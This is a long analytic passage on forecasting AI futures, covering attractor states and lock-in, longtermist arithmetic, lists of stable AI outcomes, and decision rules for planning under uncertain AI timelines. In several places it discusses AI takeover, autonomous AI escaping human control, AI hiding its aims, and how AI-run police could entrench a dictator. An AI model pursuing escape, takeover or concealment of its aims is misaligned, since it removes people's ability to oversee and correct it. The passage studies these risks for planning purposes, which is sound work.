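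The objection to the date still seems right, because the length of the pause is supposed to depend on when researchers learn to make superintelligence safe, and nobody knows when that will be. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar agreement led by the United States and China, but one that lasts until AI development can proceed without catastrophic risks. That condition is harder to put in a headline than a date, but readers are less likely to mistake it for a forecast or a deadline.

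A reader of the project's announcement also pointed out that the scenario doesn't consider whether the American government might take over the AI companies. The government has nationalised private firms before, and voters might like the idea. The reader doubts that politicians would leave superintelligence in private hands if they came to believe it was near and extremely dangerous. A takeover might make the deal with China easier to enforce, but it would put the most powerful AI under a single president, which is one of the outcomes Plan A tries to prevent.

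A more urgent difficulty is that the authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, while in the interview the president faces the decision about Plan A in 2028 or 2029. Zvi writes that he has seen no plan likely to make superintelligence go well if it comes in 2027. If the new forecast is right, the deal has to happen before the election campaign in which the scenario's candidates start competing to propose dramatic action on AI.

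## What do attractor states add to a picture of AI's future, and what do they hide?

Forecasters who disagree about whether transformative AI will arrive in 2027 or 2035 can still ask where the world would end up afterwards. One way to answer is to describe attractor states, conditions the world tends to stay in for a very long time once it enters them. People who take this approach care less about when AI overtakes human researchers than about whether the result is, say, a permanent dictatorship.

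### Staying put and being pulled in

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, the philosophers Greaves and MacAskill argue that a philanthropist should usually choose among the options that do most for the very distant future. Critics object that nobody can predictably influence a future that distant, and Greaves and MacAskill use the idea of attractor states to answer them.

In their definition, every possible condition of the world at a single moment is a point in an enormous space, and history is a path through that space. An attractor state is a region that the path tends to stay in for an extremely long time once it enters. Suppose there are two such regions, one much better than the other, and the world will probably settle into one of them fairly soon. Changing the odds of which one it enters would then have effects that last about as long as the world stays there.

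Human extinction is their clearest example of an attractor state, since humans would almost certainly not evolve again. Human survival is another, though less secure. They also suggest a world government, which would have no foreign rivals to topple it and could use surveillance and AI-controlled police to prevent a revolt. An AI more intelligent than humans could also qualify, because its goals could last as long as its code kept being copied. They are less sure about climate change, whose damage might be permanent or might mostly be a costly period of adjustment.

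Mathematicians use the word more strictly. A system in an attractor stays there, and a system that starts close enough converges to it. The attractor's basin is the set of all starting points that lead to it. For example, a quantity x that changes at the rate x − x³ has attractors at 1 and −1, and every positive starting point is in the basin of 1. If x starts at 0.1, it takes about 3 units of time to reach 0.9, and if it starts at 0.01, it takes about 5.3. Both starting points are in the same basin, so knowing the basin lets us predict where x will end up but not how long it will take to get close.

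Under Greaves and MacAskill's definition, an attractor state is one that the world would stay in once it got there. Extinction qualifies because it is permanent, whether or not anything is pulling humanity towards it. Showing that the world would stay in a state takes different evidence from showing that it is drifting towards that state. For a dictatorship, we would study how dictatorships end to support the first claim and how they begin to support the second. Writers on AI often use "attractor" to make both claims but argue for only one.

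### Odds without dates

Suppose the world is unsettled today. Each decade, it has a 10% chance of settling into end state A and a 5% chance of settling into end state B, and it never leaves either. Let x be the chance that it ends up in A. In the first decade it reaches A with a probability of 0.10, and with a probability of 0.85 it is back where it started, so:

x = 0.10 + 0.85x

This gives x = 0.10 ÷ 0.15, so A wins two times in three. The wait averages 1 ÷ 0.15, or about 6.7 decades.

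If both chances are halved, the average wait doubles to more than 13 decades, but the world still ends up in A two times in three. Someone who knows only that A is twice as likely as B therefore can't tell whether to expect the world to settle in the 2090s or the 2150s.

A delay leaves the odds unchanged only if it slows A and B equally. Suppose that after 30 years a new safety technique cuts the rate of B from half of A's to a tenth of A's. At the original pace, the chance of ending up in A is 82%. At half the pace, the world is more likely to still be in neither state when the technique arrives, and the chance of A rises to 86%. People who want to delay superintelligence are counting on this kind of progress.

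### Lock-in and path-dependence

Many people call such outcomes "lock-in". In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill finds the term awkward because it suggests a state nobody can escape. A ruler who could change society but never wants to would have the same effect. Defining lock-in as any state that persists doesn't help much, because a locked-in society could still keep changing, for example through endless booms and busts.

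The best definition of lock-in he knows is by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They say a feature of the world becomes locked in at a particular time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards. Lock-in is therefore an event, while an attractor state is a region the world can be in. In the example above, a treaty that raised the chance of A from 67% to 95% would lock in a great deal while the world was still unsettled.

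MacAskill's main concept is persistent path-dependence. An effect is persistently path-dependent if history could easily have gone differently, if the effect lasts for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and if it changes how good we should expect the distant future to be. The Sun will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable, which is a very stable outcome but not path-dependent, because no choice we make now will prevent it. By contrast, whether the United States or China dominates the world after superintelligence could matter for a very long time, even if the winner's system of government later changes beyond recognition.

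### When end states leak

Real end states may not hold forever. Suppose a world in A has a 2% chance of moving to B each century, and a world in B has a 1% chance of moving to A. If P is the chance of being in A this century, the chance for next century is:

0.98P + 0.01(1 − P) = 0.01 + 0.97P

The difference between a world that started in A and one that started in B therefore shrinks by 3% a century.

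| Centuries later | Chance of being in A, having started in A | Chance of being in A, having started in B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 100 points |
| 10 | 82.5% | 8.8% | 73.7 points |
| 50 | 47.9% | 26.1% | 21.8 points |
| 100 | 36.5% | 31.7% | 4.8 points |

After 100 centuries, less than 5% of the initial difference remains. In the long run, both worlds spend only a third of their time in A, because visits to B last twice as long. So the unsettled world spends most of its time in B, even though it was more likely to enter A first.

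Critics of longtermism suspect that nearly all the effects of our actions fade like this. Greaves and MacAskill call this the washing-out hypothesis and consider it the most serious objection to their view.

An effect that fades can still be valuable. Adding up 100%, 97%, 94.1% and so on gives about 33, so starting in A rather than B is worth about 33 full centuries of the difference between them. That is a lot compared with a project whose benefits end within a lifetime. But if civilisation lasted a billion years, 33 centuries would be only about three millionths of that time.

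A calculation in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* shows how much persistence the argument needs. It supposes a 1% chance that a world government forms within a century, and that $1 billion of grants would make the average life under it 0.1% better. The improvement has a 0.1% chance of lasting until civilisation ends. If a quadrillion future people are expected, each $10,000 of the grants does as much good as saving 100 lives. The same $10,000 would save about three lives through the Against Malaria Foundation.

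On those inputs, with 10 billion people per century, each century that the improvement lasts is worth one life, so it has to last about three centuries on average to match the malaria charity. It does not need to last forever, but three centuries is longer than the US Constitution has lasted so far, and the other inputs are guesses.

### Tarsney's model

The philosopher Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, includes fading in a formal model. He compares two ways to spend $1 million. One is to fund public health programmes in poor countries, which would add an estimated 10,000 years of healthy life. The other is to reduce the risk that humanity doesn't survive the next thousand years.

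The second option has a lasting benefit only if a civilisation that survives keeps surviving, and if one that died out would have stayed extinct. Tarsney calls these persistence and complement persistence. A later catastrophe could destroy the civilisation, or another intelligent species could evolve and replace one that died out. After either kind of "nullifying event", what the philanthropist did no longer matters. If such events occur at an average rate r, the chance that none has happened by time t is e^(−rt). In the leaky example, r is 3% a century, so about 5% of the benefit is left after 100 centuries, as in the table.

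The value of the grant is then:

p × ∫ (value of civilisation at time t) × e^(−rt) dt

Here p is how much the grant raises humanity's chance of surviving the thousand years. Tarsney deliberately estimates it very low, at 2 in 100 trillion. He supposes that if all of humanity worked on nothing else for a thousand years, it could raise its chance of survival by one percentage point. He then credits the $1 million grant with two trillionths of that gain, in proportion to its share of the work.

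If civilisation stays the same size, the integral is proportional to 1/r. With 10 billion people continuing to live good lives on Earth, reducing the risk beats public health on these figures only if nullifying events come less often than once every 50 million years. If civilisation spreads through space at a constant speed, its resources grow roughly with the cube of time, so the integral is roughly proportional to 1/r⁴. Halving the rate of nullifying events then makes the grant about 16 times as valuable, compared with twice as valuable if civilisation stays the same size.

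Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism looks robust for someone who simply maximises expected value, but that on some plausible views of the world it depends on tiny probabilities of astronomical payoffs. In the leaky example, for instance, suppose we think there is a 99% chance that the leak is 3% a century and a 1% chance that it is a thousand times smaller. About nine-tenths of the expected benefit of starting in A then comes from the 1% chance. Someone could accept this calculation and still reasonably hesitate to base her decisions on it.

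### Could AI stop the leaks?

This arithmetic assumes that the leak stays constant, but MacAskill argues in the Forethought essay that advanced AI could shrink it. He accepts that civilisation has always been in flux but compares it to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably until it settles into a slot. Societies have kept changing partly because rulers die and can't fix their successors' values, and partly because of shocks such as new technology, disasters and foreign rivals. AI could remove many of these causes.

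MacAskill's main example is a dominant power that wants to preserve a constitution. It trains an AGI to understand and enforce the constitution, then gives the AGI authority over police and military forces that consist largely of AIs and robots. It keeps copies of the AGI in several places in case one is destroyed. As the working AGIs learn and change, the power reloads the original to check that they are still faithful. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the US Constitution means.

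He gives several other routes. A dictator could live indefinitely, or copy his mind and fill the army and police with the copies. A government could design citizens who never want to rebel. Zealots could alter their own minds so that no evidence would ever change their beliefs. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever claims them first could keep them. Once a civilisation has discovered nearly everything, no new invention will unseat its rulers.

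The rulers wouldn't need all of this at the start. They could use 10 secure years to make the next 20 secure, and those 20 to secure the following 40, which MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose each period carries a 10% risk of losing power. The regime then has a 35% chance of surviving ten periods, or 10,230 years, but it will almost certainly fall eventually. If the risk instead halves with each period, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the regime has about an 81% chance of never losing power. The washing-out objection therefore depends on how quickly the risk of losing power falls, as well as on how large it is today.

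MacAskill expects the variance in how good the future could be to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover. This is a personal estimate, and nobody has yet built any of the mechanisms behind it. An AGI that enforces a constitution would first have to be reliably aligned. Extra copies would protect it from a bomb but not from a flaw they all share. Reloading the original could reveal that its successors disagree with it, but someone would still have to decide whether the successors have drifted or the original has misunderstood circumstances its makers did not foresee.

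But assuming that change must continue because it always has would be just as speculative. No earlier regime could copy its officials or keep its founder alive. MacAskill's argument needs only a reasonable chance that some of these mechanisms work, and he has made a good case for that.

He is less convinced that extinction is special. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks another species would probably develop a technological civilisation before the Earth becomes uninhabitable. Even if none did, he puts the chance of aliens eventually settling our part of the universe at around 50%. If these replacements were as good as we are, he suggests, preventing extinction could be worth about 75% less than it first appears. Whether extinction is a stable end state therefore depends on whether we define that state as the absence of humans, which could be permanent, or the absence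 of civilisation, which might not be.

### Four endings for AI

In early 2025, a blogger who writes about AI forecasting tried to describe what it would mean to have avoided the major risks from AI, and listed four stable outcomes. The last column below gives one way each could fail.

| Outcome | Safeguard in the description | What could end it |
|---|---|---|
| Major powers agree never to develop dangerous AI | Monitoring of all significant data centres, with severe punishments | A method so efficient that it needs no large data centre |
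| Superintelligence exists only as a tool without goals | Strict control over what people ask it to do | Someone builds a version that acts on its own |
| One aligned superintelligence follows human instructions | Security against tampering and against a human seizing control | The people giving the instructions use them to remove the security |
| Several superintelligences share an economy with humans | Checks, such as formal proofs, that each one is harmless | A mistaken proof, or competition that gradually leaves humans with no influence |

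Each outcome is stable because its description includes a safeguard that works. The list therefore usefully specifies what safety would require, but it isn't evidence that anyone could achieve safety or make it last. The blogger also describes a fifth world, in which AIs can own property and vote. AIs there might come to outnumber humans and have nearly all the votes, so this world sounds more like a transitional stage than a stable outcome.

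Treaties provide some evidence about the first outcome, but their records are short. A treaty with a 5% chance of collapsing each year would have about a 5% chance of lasting 60 years. Even a perfect 60-year record is therefore not enough to confidently rule out an annual chance of collapse of almost 5%, which is far higher than the 3% a century in the example. The other three outcomes need superintelligence, so they have no record.

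The blogger acknowledges that the list is incomplete, and it was meant to cover only good outcomes. Anyone who wanted to put odds on the future would have to add extinction, a civilisation run by AIs after a takeover, a permanent dictatorship, a lasting balance between several well-defended powers, and a world that never settles. A forecaster who left out the last would be assuming that the world must eventually settle, which is part of what she is trying to find out.

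### Chaos, oppression and a third attractor

Daniel Schmachtenberger, a founding member of the Consilience Project, has popularised a shorter list. Center for Humane Technology's *A Problem Well-Stated Is Half-Solved with Daniel Schmachtenberger* (2021) summarises his view that the world is gravitating towards either oppression, as in China's digital authoritarianism, or chaos, as in the failure of Western states to keep markets in check. He calls for a "third attractor" that would manage the danger of global catastrophe without turning into either. He thinks this third attractor has to be the people, if they are well educated and have humane technology.

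*In Search of the Third Attractor Part 1*, his own Consilience Project's account of a later conversation, similarly describes chaotic breakdown and authoritarian control as two of the most likely outcomes of ever more powerful technology, and raises the question of what a third would look like.

Tristan Harris, whom Schmachtenberger has mentored, applied the picture to AI in a TED talk. In *The Narrow Path*, Harris (2025) argues that giving everyone access to powerful AI would probably lead to chaos, with floods of fake content, fraud, hacking and dangerous biology. He argues that if only a few companies or governments control it, the result would probably be dystopia. In Singju Post's transcript of the talk, he calls chaos an "endgame attractor", a phrase that doesn't appear in the edited text.

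Schmachtenberger argues that something is pulling the world towards disaster. On the podcast The Great Simplification, he says that companies and countries feel forced to race because a rival would win if they held back, while people who see more opportunity than risk rush ahead of everyone else. This is a plausible account of how the world could enter a bad state, but it doesn't show that the world would stay there.

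Chaos seems especially unlikely to last. Harris says that people might respond to it by locking AI down, which would lead to dystopia. If dystopias then collapsed back into chaos, the lasting condition would be the cycle between the two. Chaos could be permanent if it damaged civilisation too badly for anyone to respond, but that would be closer to extinction than to widespread online scams.

The case for a lasting dystopia is stronger, because most of MacAskill's mechanisms would help a dictator. But China's present system is weak evidence for a lasting dystopia, since China has powerful foreign rivals and its leaders still grow old.

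The third attractor has the least support. Neither Harris nor the Center for Humane Technology's summary explains why a wise and well-educated public would stay that way. Harris's "narrow path" suggests the opposite, since people have to keep steering to stay on one. The path may well be the more accurate image, since democracies need constant maintenance too. A good future would still be worth having if it needed the same.

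The list also leaves out mixtures. For example, a government could restrict AI that helps design viruses but let anyone use an AI tutor. Harris would probably approve, since he wants AI's power matched with responsibility at every level. A bigger omission is AI that escapes human control. Harris says his choice between chaos and dystopia assumes AI can be controlled, then argues that it can't be controlled reliably. Schmachtenberger also distinguishes AI's role in making every other danger worse from the danger of an autonomous AI with its own goals. A world run by such an AI might last longer than either bad attractor, but it doesn't fit neatly under either.

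### Using end states without losing the journey

Despite these gaps, thinking about end states can correct some problems with single stories. An end state, like a date, can be far more likely than any one story that leads to it, so a planner can put the chance of humans permanently losing control to AI at 10% or 20% without defending a particular story of how it would happen. The planner can also pay more attention to decisions that would be hard to undo. For example, an official comparing two rules for military AI could ask which one a later government could still repeal.

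But she would learn little about the years in between. In the example with a 67-year average wait, the world has a 61% chance of still being unsettled after 30 years, and a 20% chance after a century. An official could spend her whole career dealing with unemployment, cyberattacks and arms races before the world reaches any end state. The wait would be much shorter if AI moves as fast as in AI 2027, but she couldn't learn that from a list of end states.

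Thinking in attractor states also makes it easy to ignore harm along the way. Two routes to A lead to the same end state, even if one passes through a terrible war. Greaves and MacAskill accept much of this, since they treat short-run effects as "little more than tie-breakers". They can add that a war would probably also change the odds of the end states, and they include preventing a war among their examples of useful work.

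How far we should accept their reply depends on the size of the leak. With a leak of 3% a century, raising the chance of A by one percentage point is worth about as much as 33 years of living in A rather than B. A war that did more damage than that would outweigh the gain. If the leak were a thousand times smaller, the same percentage point would be worth 333 centuries, and almost no war would outweigh it. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, so it would be reckless to accept a certain catastrophe for a slightly better chance of A.

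Some lasting effects don't involve an end state. Tarsney gives the example of a society whose moral values wander at random, as likely to improve as to get worse at each step. If someone moves it one step in the right direction, its expected position is one step better at every later time, although it never settles anywhere. Speeding up progress is another example. Greaves and MacAskill reckon that reaching every later stage a year earlier could in effect add a year at the final level of welfare. That extra year is worth a modest amount if welfare soon levels off and an enormous amount if civilisation fills the galaxy. But speeding up progress may be worth nothing if the final catastrophe also comes a year earlier.

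Broad labels can also hide important differences. "World government" could mean a constitution that serves everyone or one that favours the few countries that were powerful when it was written. A single label may not fit a split world, where one country is locked into a dictatorship and its neighbour is still free to change. A planner can describe the end states in more detail, but more detailed states are less likely to last. A dictatorship might survive for a thousand years, for example, but its tax policy probably wouldn't. The descriptions most likely to stay true therefore tend to include the least about what life would be like.

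The word "attractor" can also make an outcome sound inevitable, which is a misreading of Greaves and MacAskill. They are interested in worlds that haven't settled yet, because people can still influence which way those worlds go. Harris warns that believing an outcome is inevitable can be self-fulfilling. He points to the nuclear test ban and the Montreal Protocol, which protected the ozone layer, as cases where countries changed a course that might have looked fixed, though he admits that AI is much harder.

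The opposite reaction may be more dangerous. Someone who believes the world is about to enter a permanent state may try to choose that state before her opponents do. MacAskill recognises this temptation. Leaving the future open could seem morally reckless to a democrat who fears a fascist takeover, and a fascist could reason the same way about democracy. Keeping the future open for another few decades would be a reasonable aim for both, but it is easy to leave off a list of attractor states because it isn't an end state.

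## How can a plan be tested against several dates and outcomes?

An official who wants to keep the future open must still decide how to divide this year's budget when transformative AI could arrive in 2028 or 2045. She can score each plan against several dates and then use a rule to choose a plan, though different reasonable rules can favour different plans.

### Three plans, three dates

In the invented example below, the official gives early arrival a 30% chance, middle arrival 40% and late arrival 30%. She can spend her budget on a crash programme of emergency measures, on slowly building institutions such as an AI inspectorate, or on a mixture of the two. Each score shows how much good a plan would do if AI arrived at a given time.

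| Plan | Early (30%) | Middle (40%) | Late (30%) | Expected value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash programme | 10 | 3 | 1 | 4.5 | 9 |
| Slow institution-building | 0 | 8 | 10 | 6.2 | 10 |
| Mixture | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 4 |

If she plans only for a story in which AI arrives early, she will choose the crash programme. If she instead calculates expected value by multiplying each score by its probability and adding the results, institution-building narrowly wins, with 0.3 × 0 + 0.4 × 8 + 0.3 × 10 = 6.2.

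A plan's regret is the gap between its score and the best score available for the date when AI arrives. If AI arrives late, the crash programme scores 1 when institution-building would have scored 10, so its regret is 9. The mixture's regret is never more than 4, so an official who wants the smallest worst-case regret will choose it.

### When each rule is defensible

Planning for a single story suits someone whose work is a small part of a larger effort. A team can reasonably prepare only for 2028 if other teams cover later dates. A single-story plan is hard to defend as a government's whole plan, because the crash programme has a 70% chance of scoring 3 or less.

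Expected value suits people who trust their odds and make many decisions, since good and bad luck then tend to even out. Here, though, the top two plans differ by only 0.2 in expected value. Nobody knows the chance of early arrival to within three percentage points, yet if the official moves three of her hundred beads from middle to early arrival, institution-building drops to 5.96 and the mixture scores higher.

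The official can also use the calculation to find how likely early arrival must be for each plan to have the highest expected value. If the chance of late arrival stays at 30%, institution-building is best when the chance of early arrival is below 32.5%, the crash programme is best when it is above about 51%, and the mixture is best in between. She may not know whether the chance of early arrival is 30% or 40%, but if she is fairly sure it's below half, she can rule out the crash programme.

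Minimising the largest regret doesn't require odds, which helps when people have to agree on a plan but disagree about the forecast. But it gives a date with a 1% chance as much influence as one with a 60% chance. The answer can also change when someone adds a plan that nobody ends up choosing. Suppose a colleague proposes founding a university, with scores of −2, 0 and 17. The early score is negative because the university would hire people away from urgent work. Adding this plan raises the mixture's largest regret from 4 to 11. The university's largest regret is 12 and institution-building's is still 10, so institution-building becomes the preferred plan.

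*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (80,000 Hours, 2026) reports that Ord, who argued for taking late arrival seriously, counts minimising regret instead of maximising impact among 14 common mistakes. People imagine how they would feel if AI made years of their work obsolete, but feeling like a "chump" doesn't show that the decision was wrong when they made it. That is a good reply to someone avoiding an unpleasant feeling, but it is less convincing against an official who doesn't trust any estimate of the odds. Even if she does trust her odds, the mixture lowers her average score by only 0.2 points, which seems reasonable for a plan that never scores below 6.

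The mixture's scores also depend on the assumption that the first half of the money spent on any plan does more good than the second half. If the good done were proportional to spending, putting half the budget into each of the other two plans would score 5, 5.5 and 5.5, for an expected value of 5.35, instead of the 6 in the table. Without diminishing returns or some similar advantage, a mixture can't have a higher expected value than the better of the plans in it.

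### Running a plan through many futures

Real plans have to allow for more than three possible dates, and for uncertainties besides the date. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, set out a method for "deep uncertainty", where people don't know, or can't agree on, how the world works, how likely different futures are or which outcomes are better. The method, called robust decision-making, uses a computer to test plans in hundreds to millions of futures. The aim is to find a plan that does reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of futures, judged by the values of everyone involved.

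They start by sorting the problem into four parts. For an invented agency that inspects AI developers, the parts might be:

- **Uncertainties:** AI arrives in 1 to 10 years, and there are 1 to 10 developers.
- **Levers:** the agency decides how many inspectors to hire and when.
- **Relationships:** each developer needs ten inspectors.
- **Measure:** the plan succeeds if there are enough inspectors when AI arrives.

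Combining the two uncertainties gives 100 futures. The agency runs its plan through all of them, looks for what the failures have in common, revises the plan and runs it again.

| Plan | Failures out of 100 | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Hire ten inspectors a year | 45 | There are more developers than years to prepare |
| Also borrow 30 inspectors at the start | 21 | There are at least four more developers than years |
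| Also double hiring after two years if there are more than five developers | 15 | AI arrives within four years, usually with many developers |

The last revision makes the plan adaptive, because the agency's actions in the third year depend on what it has seen by then. Lempert and colleagues expect robust plans to be adaptive in practice. The agency can infer from the remaining failures that faster hiring in later years won't help much more. It may need something different, such as a legal power to delay a release until inspectors are available.

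The 100 futures aren't equally likely, so failing in 15 of them doesn't mean a 15% chance of failure. The agency can leave the odds until the end and then ask whether those 15 futures are likely enough to justify the cost of another measure, which is easier than estimating how likely every future is.

Lempert and colleagues tried the method on economic growth and the environment over the 21st century. None of their fixed strategies, including a "crash effort", was robust. They then tested strategies built around near-term milestones. They used a computer to search for the future in which one of these did worst, and used what they learned to find a better strategy. They searched for the new strategy's worst case too, then tested it against surprises.

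In ordinary scenario planning, a team picks its stories before anyone has proposed a plan. Here, the team starts with a plan and writes stories about the futures in which it fails. This makes it harder to overlook an awkward combination of conditions. For example, the Government Office for Science has no scenario in which extremely capable AI stays under control, but a computer that varied capability and safety separately would include that future automatically.

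The weak point of this method is the relationships it assumes. A computer can correctly work out the consequences of the agency's assumptions, but it can't be used to check whether each developer needs ten inspectors. For AI, people disagree about much more basic relationships, such as how quickly AI will speed up its own development. The agency could run several rival models, but if they are all wrong in the same way, simulating a million futures instead of five won't correct the error.

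### Has anyone applied it to AI?

Lempert (2015) lists terrorism insurance and the management of the Colorado River basin among the uses of robust decision-making. No one seems to have published a full analysis of this kind for transformative AI, but *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tries some of the method's principles.

They want governments to stop preparing mainly for the threats that seem most likely. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations didn't allow for people without symptoms spreading a disease, as happened with Covid-19. For AI, the team considered four dangers: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. They combined three yes/no factors to get eight types of scenario for each danger. They then assessed government capabilities,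 such as containing an AI system already in use, by asking whether each one would apply in a scenario, could be ready in time, had a substitute, would work and would harm anyone else.

Mengesha and colleagues could apply several decision rules to the same ratings. Two capabilities, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries, ranked at or near the top under most of the rules. The researchers suggest that if this finding holds up, a government could start preparing before it has settled how much risk to accept.

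The rules agree partly because four of the five count a capability only if it scores at least 2 out of 3 for effectiveness, so they draw on many of the same ratings. The rule that requires a 3 gives a very different ranking. Under it, mobilising institutions qualifies in only 4% of scenarios, while containing an AI system already in use ranks first, at 32%.

The team covered only 13 of 65 capabilities, rated each at most twice and did most of the judging themselves. They call the ranking provisional. They also didn't simulate how a crisis would develop or revise a plan after finding where it failed, the steps that distinguish robust decision-making from a large table of scores. The pilot does show that a small team can build such a table, and that most of the capabilities it rated would not be ready in time without advance preparation.

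### Who should prepare for which date?

A government can fund a mixture of plans, but one person usually can't carry out a crash programme and build an institution at the same time. Ord therefore recommends that people specialise. Each person should work on the date where they have the most to offer, and the AI safety community should make sure somebody is preparing for each plausible date. He disagrees with people who say that everyone should choose projects with quick results. The risk that AI arrives first might cut the expected value of a five-year project by a fifth or even a half, but the project would still be worth doing if it otherwise had ten times the impact of a quicker one.

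Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, co-wrote *AI 2040* and gave odds for its plans. In a reply to Ord's essay on broad timelines, he agrees with many of Ord's points but thinks most people should focus on early arrival. He puts the chance of fully automated AI research at about 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. He also thinks work aimed at early dates does more good if its date turns out to be right, because fewer people are doing it, early arrival is more dangerous, and it's easier to design measures for a world that resembles today's.

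His other argument is that work aimed at an early date usually remains useful if AI arrives late, while work aimed at a late date transfers less well. The ranking in the official's table depends on how well the early work transfers. The crash programme scores only 3 for middle arrival and 1 for late. If those scores were 6 and 5, its expected value would rise from 4.5 to 6.9, higher than both alternatives. Research into detecting whether an AI is hiding its aims could plausibly transfer that well. An emergency agreement with today's leading companies probably couldn't, because of the ways Ord says 2035 may be different.

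The two positions are closer than they sound. Greenblatt says only "most people", and Ord thinks governments still give too little weight to early arrival. Neither says exactly how effort should be divided, so they could disagree about the argument and still accept the same division.

In *Enough about AI timelines*, the leader of PauseAI US, a group campaigning to halt the development of more powerful AI, argues that a plan is probably too fragile if every small revision to a forecast matters to it. This is a useful test, and the crash programme fails it. But a plan can pass the test and still depend on the date. A campaign that needs ten years to win over the public would fail if AI arrived in two, even though it would be worth running for many later arrival dates.

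### Estimating leverage

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) puts numbers on part of this dispute. It compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated in 2027, 2035 and 2045, and deliberately leaves aside how likely each date is. For work that aims to prevent an AI takeover, the calculation is:

good done = reduction in takeover risk × value of the future if there is no takeover

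The second term matters because preventing a takeover achieves less if the survivors would end up under a permanent dictatorship anyway. Two researchers, whom the study calls Mia and Will, estimated this term on a scale from 0 (as bad as a takeover) to 1 (the best achievable future). They multiplied four probabilities, each assuming that the previous dangers have been avoided. In each cell, Mia's estimate comes first.

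| Condition | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76%, 80% | 80%, 87% | 75%, 80% |
| No other catastrophe | 97%, 99% | 96%, 97% | 95%, 96% |
| People with good enough values have power | 57%, 16% | 65%, 20% | 55%, 14% |
| They think well and combine their values well | 50%, 35% | 55%, 42% | 40%, 40% |
| Value of the future | 0.21, 0.044 | 0.27, 0.068 | 0.14, 0.043 |

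Both researchers rate the 2035 future highest. Mia rates it about 30% above the 2027 future, and Will about 50%. So if someone could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 world, she would do more good in the 2027 world only if she could cut the risk there by more than about 1.3 points by Mia's ratings, or 1.5 by Will's. If she also thinks the 2035 world is twice as likely, those thresholds double to about 2.6 and 3 points.

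(Mia's figures for 2045 don't quite multiply out. They give 0.16, not 0.14, which reduces the advantage of 2035 over 2045 from 93% to about 75%.)

Later dates give the world more time to prepare, and probably a slower transition. But they also give China longer to overtake the United States, which both researchers expect to make a good outcome less likely. That risk explains much of the fall between 2035 and 2045, so a reader who expects America to keep its lead, or who is less worried about China winning, should expect a smaller fall.

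The results depend heavily on the two rows about values. If those rows had the same figures for 2035 as for 2027, the advantage of 2035 would shrink to about 4% for Mia and 6% for Will. These rows are also the hardest to estimate. Will's probability for people with good enough values is less than a third of Mia's, and Mia calls her numbers "illegible guesses". They agree that 2035 is best, which is mildly reassuring, but they worked together and had many of the same considerations in mind.

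Forethought also concludes that the best date to plan for depends on who is planning. Experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well be able to reduce takeover risk enough to make 2027 their best target. Forethought suggests that funders focus on dates closer to 2035, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. For people trying to improve the future in ways other than preventing a takeover, it tentatively suggests considering dates as late as 2045. These conclusions support Ord's view that people should specialise, but they also support Greenblatt's view as it applies to many of the likely readers of his reply.

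### Fixing signposts in advance

Whichever dates planners prepare for, they need to know when to change course. One approach is to agree beforehand on signposts, observable events that would show which scenario is unfolding. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), recommends this. It also advises governments to use forecasts to decide which scenarios to plan for, and not to optimise around any one date. Defence planners already prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is.

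They want different policies to depend on different evidence. Safety rules should depend on what AI can demonstrably do, even before companies release it. Support for research should continue regardless of the forecasts. Governments can wait for signs of displacement before helping displaced workers, but they have to build the system that delivers the help years earlier. If AI suddenly automates a great deal of work, a government that started building at the first sign of unemployment would be too late.

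Sarma and colleagues give two examples of events that should make planners reconsider any scenario with a late arrival:

- AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own.
- AI substantially automates more than 50% of AI research.

The evidence doesn't clearly show that AI had reached either signpost by autumn 2026. METR estimated in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks of at least 16 hours about half the time. If that length doubles every four months, it would reach 80 hours, or two working weeks, in a little over nine months, around the end of 2026. AI could already have reached 80 hours, since METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. But real projects are messier than test tasks, as Naam objected.

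Whether AI has reached the other signpost depends on what "substantially automates" means. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May. But in a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic used its own models to estimate that Claude "led" only 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision. Anthropic therefore passed 50% months ago if the measure is code written, but was only about halfway there in August if the measure is research and development led by Claude. That second share had been below 1% in February, so a planner who waits for an annual review could easily miss the point when it passes 50%.

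A government that adopted this signpost would need to choose the measure now, before anyone has a reason to prefer one answer. It would also need data from several companies, because one company's progress doesn't show how far the rest have come.

Signposts can go out of date quickly too. Early in 2026, Sarma and colleagues described the best models as well below expert level on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. By September, a model had solved nearly all the problems in its hardest tier, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

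The RAND report warns against treating signposts as "trip wires" that set off a fixed response. AI has already passed professional exams and other milestones that once seemed remarkable, and policy barely changed. People often dispute what a milestone means once AI reaches it, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can foresee. The warning makes sense, but without a fixed response, officials can note each signpost and do nothing. A government could instead commit to deciding by a deadline whether to change its plan. For example, a minister might have to tell parliament the decision, and the reasons for it, within 30 days of a signpost being reached.

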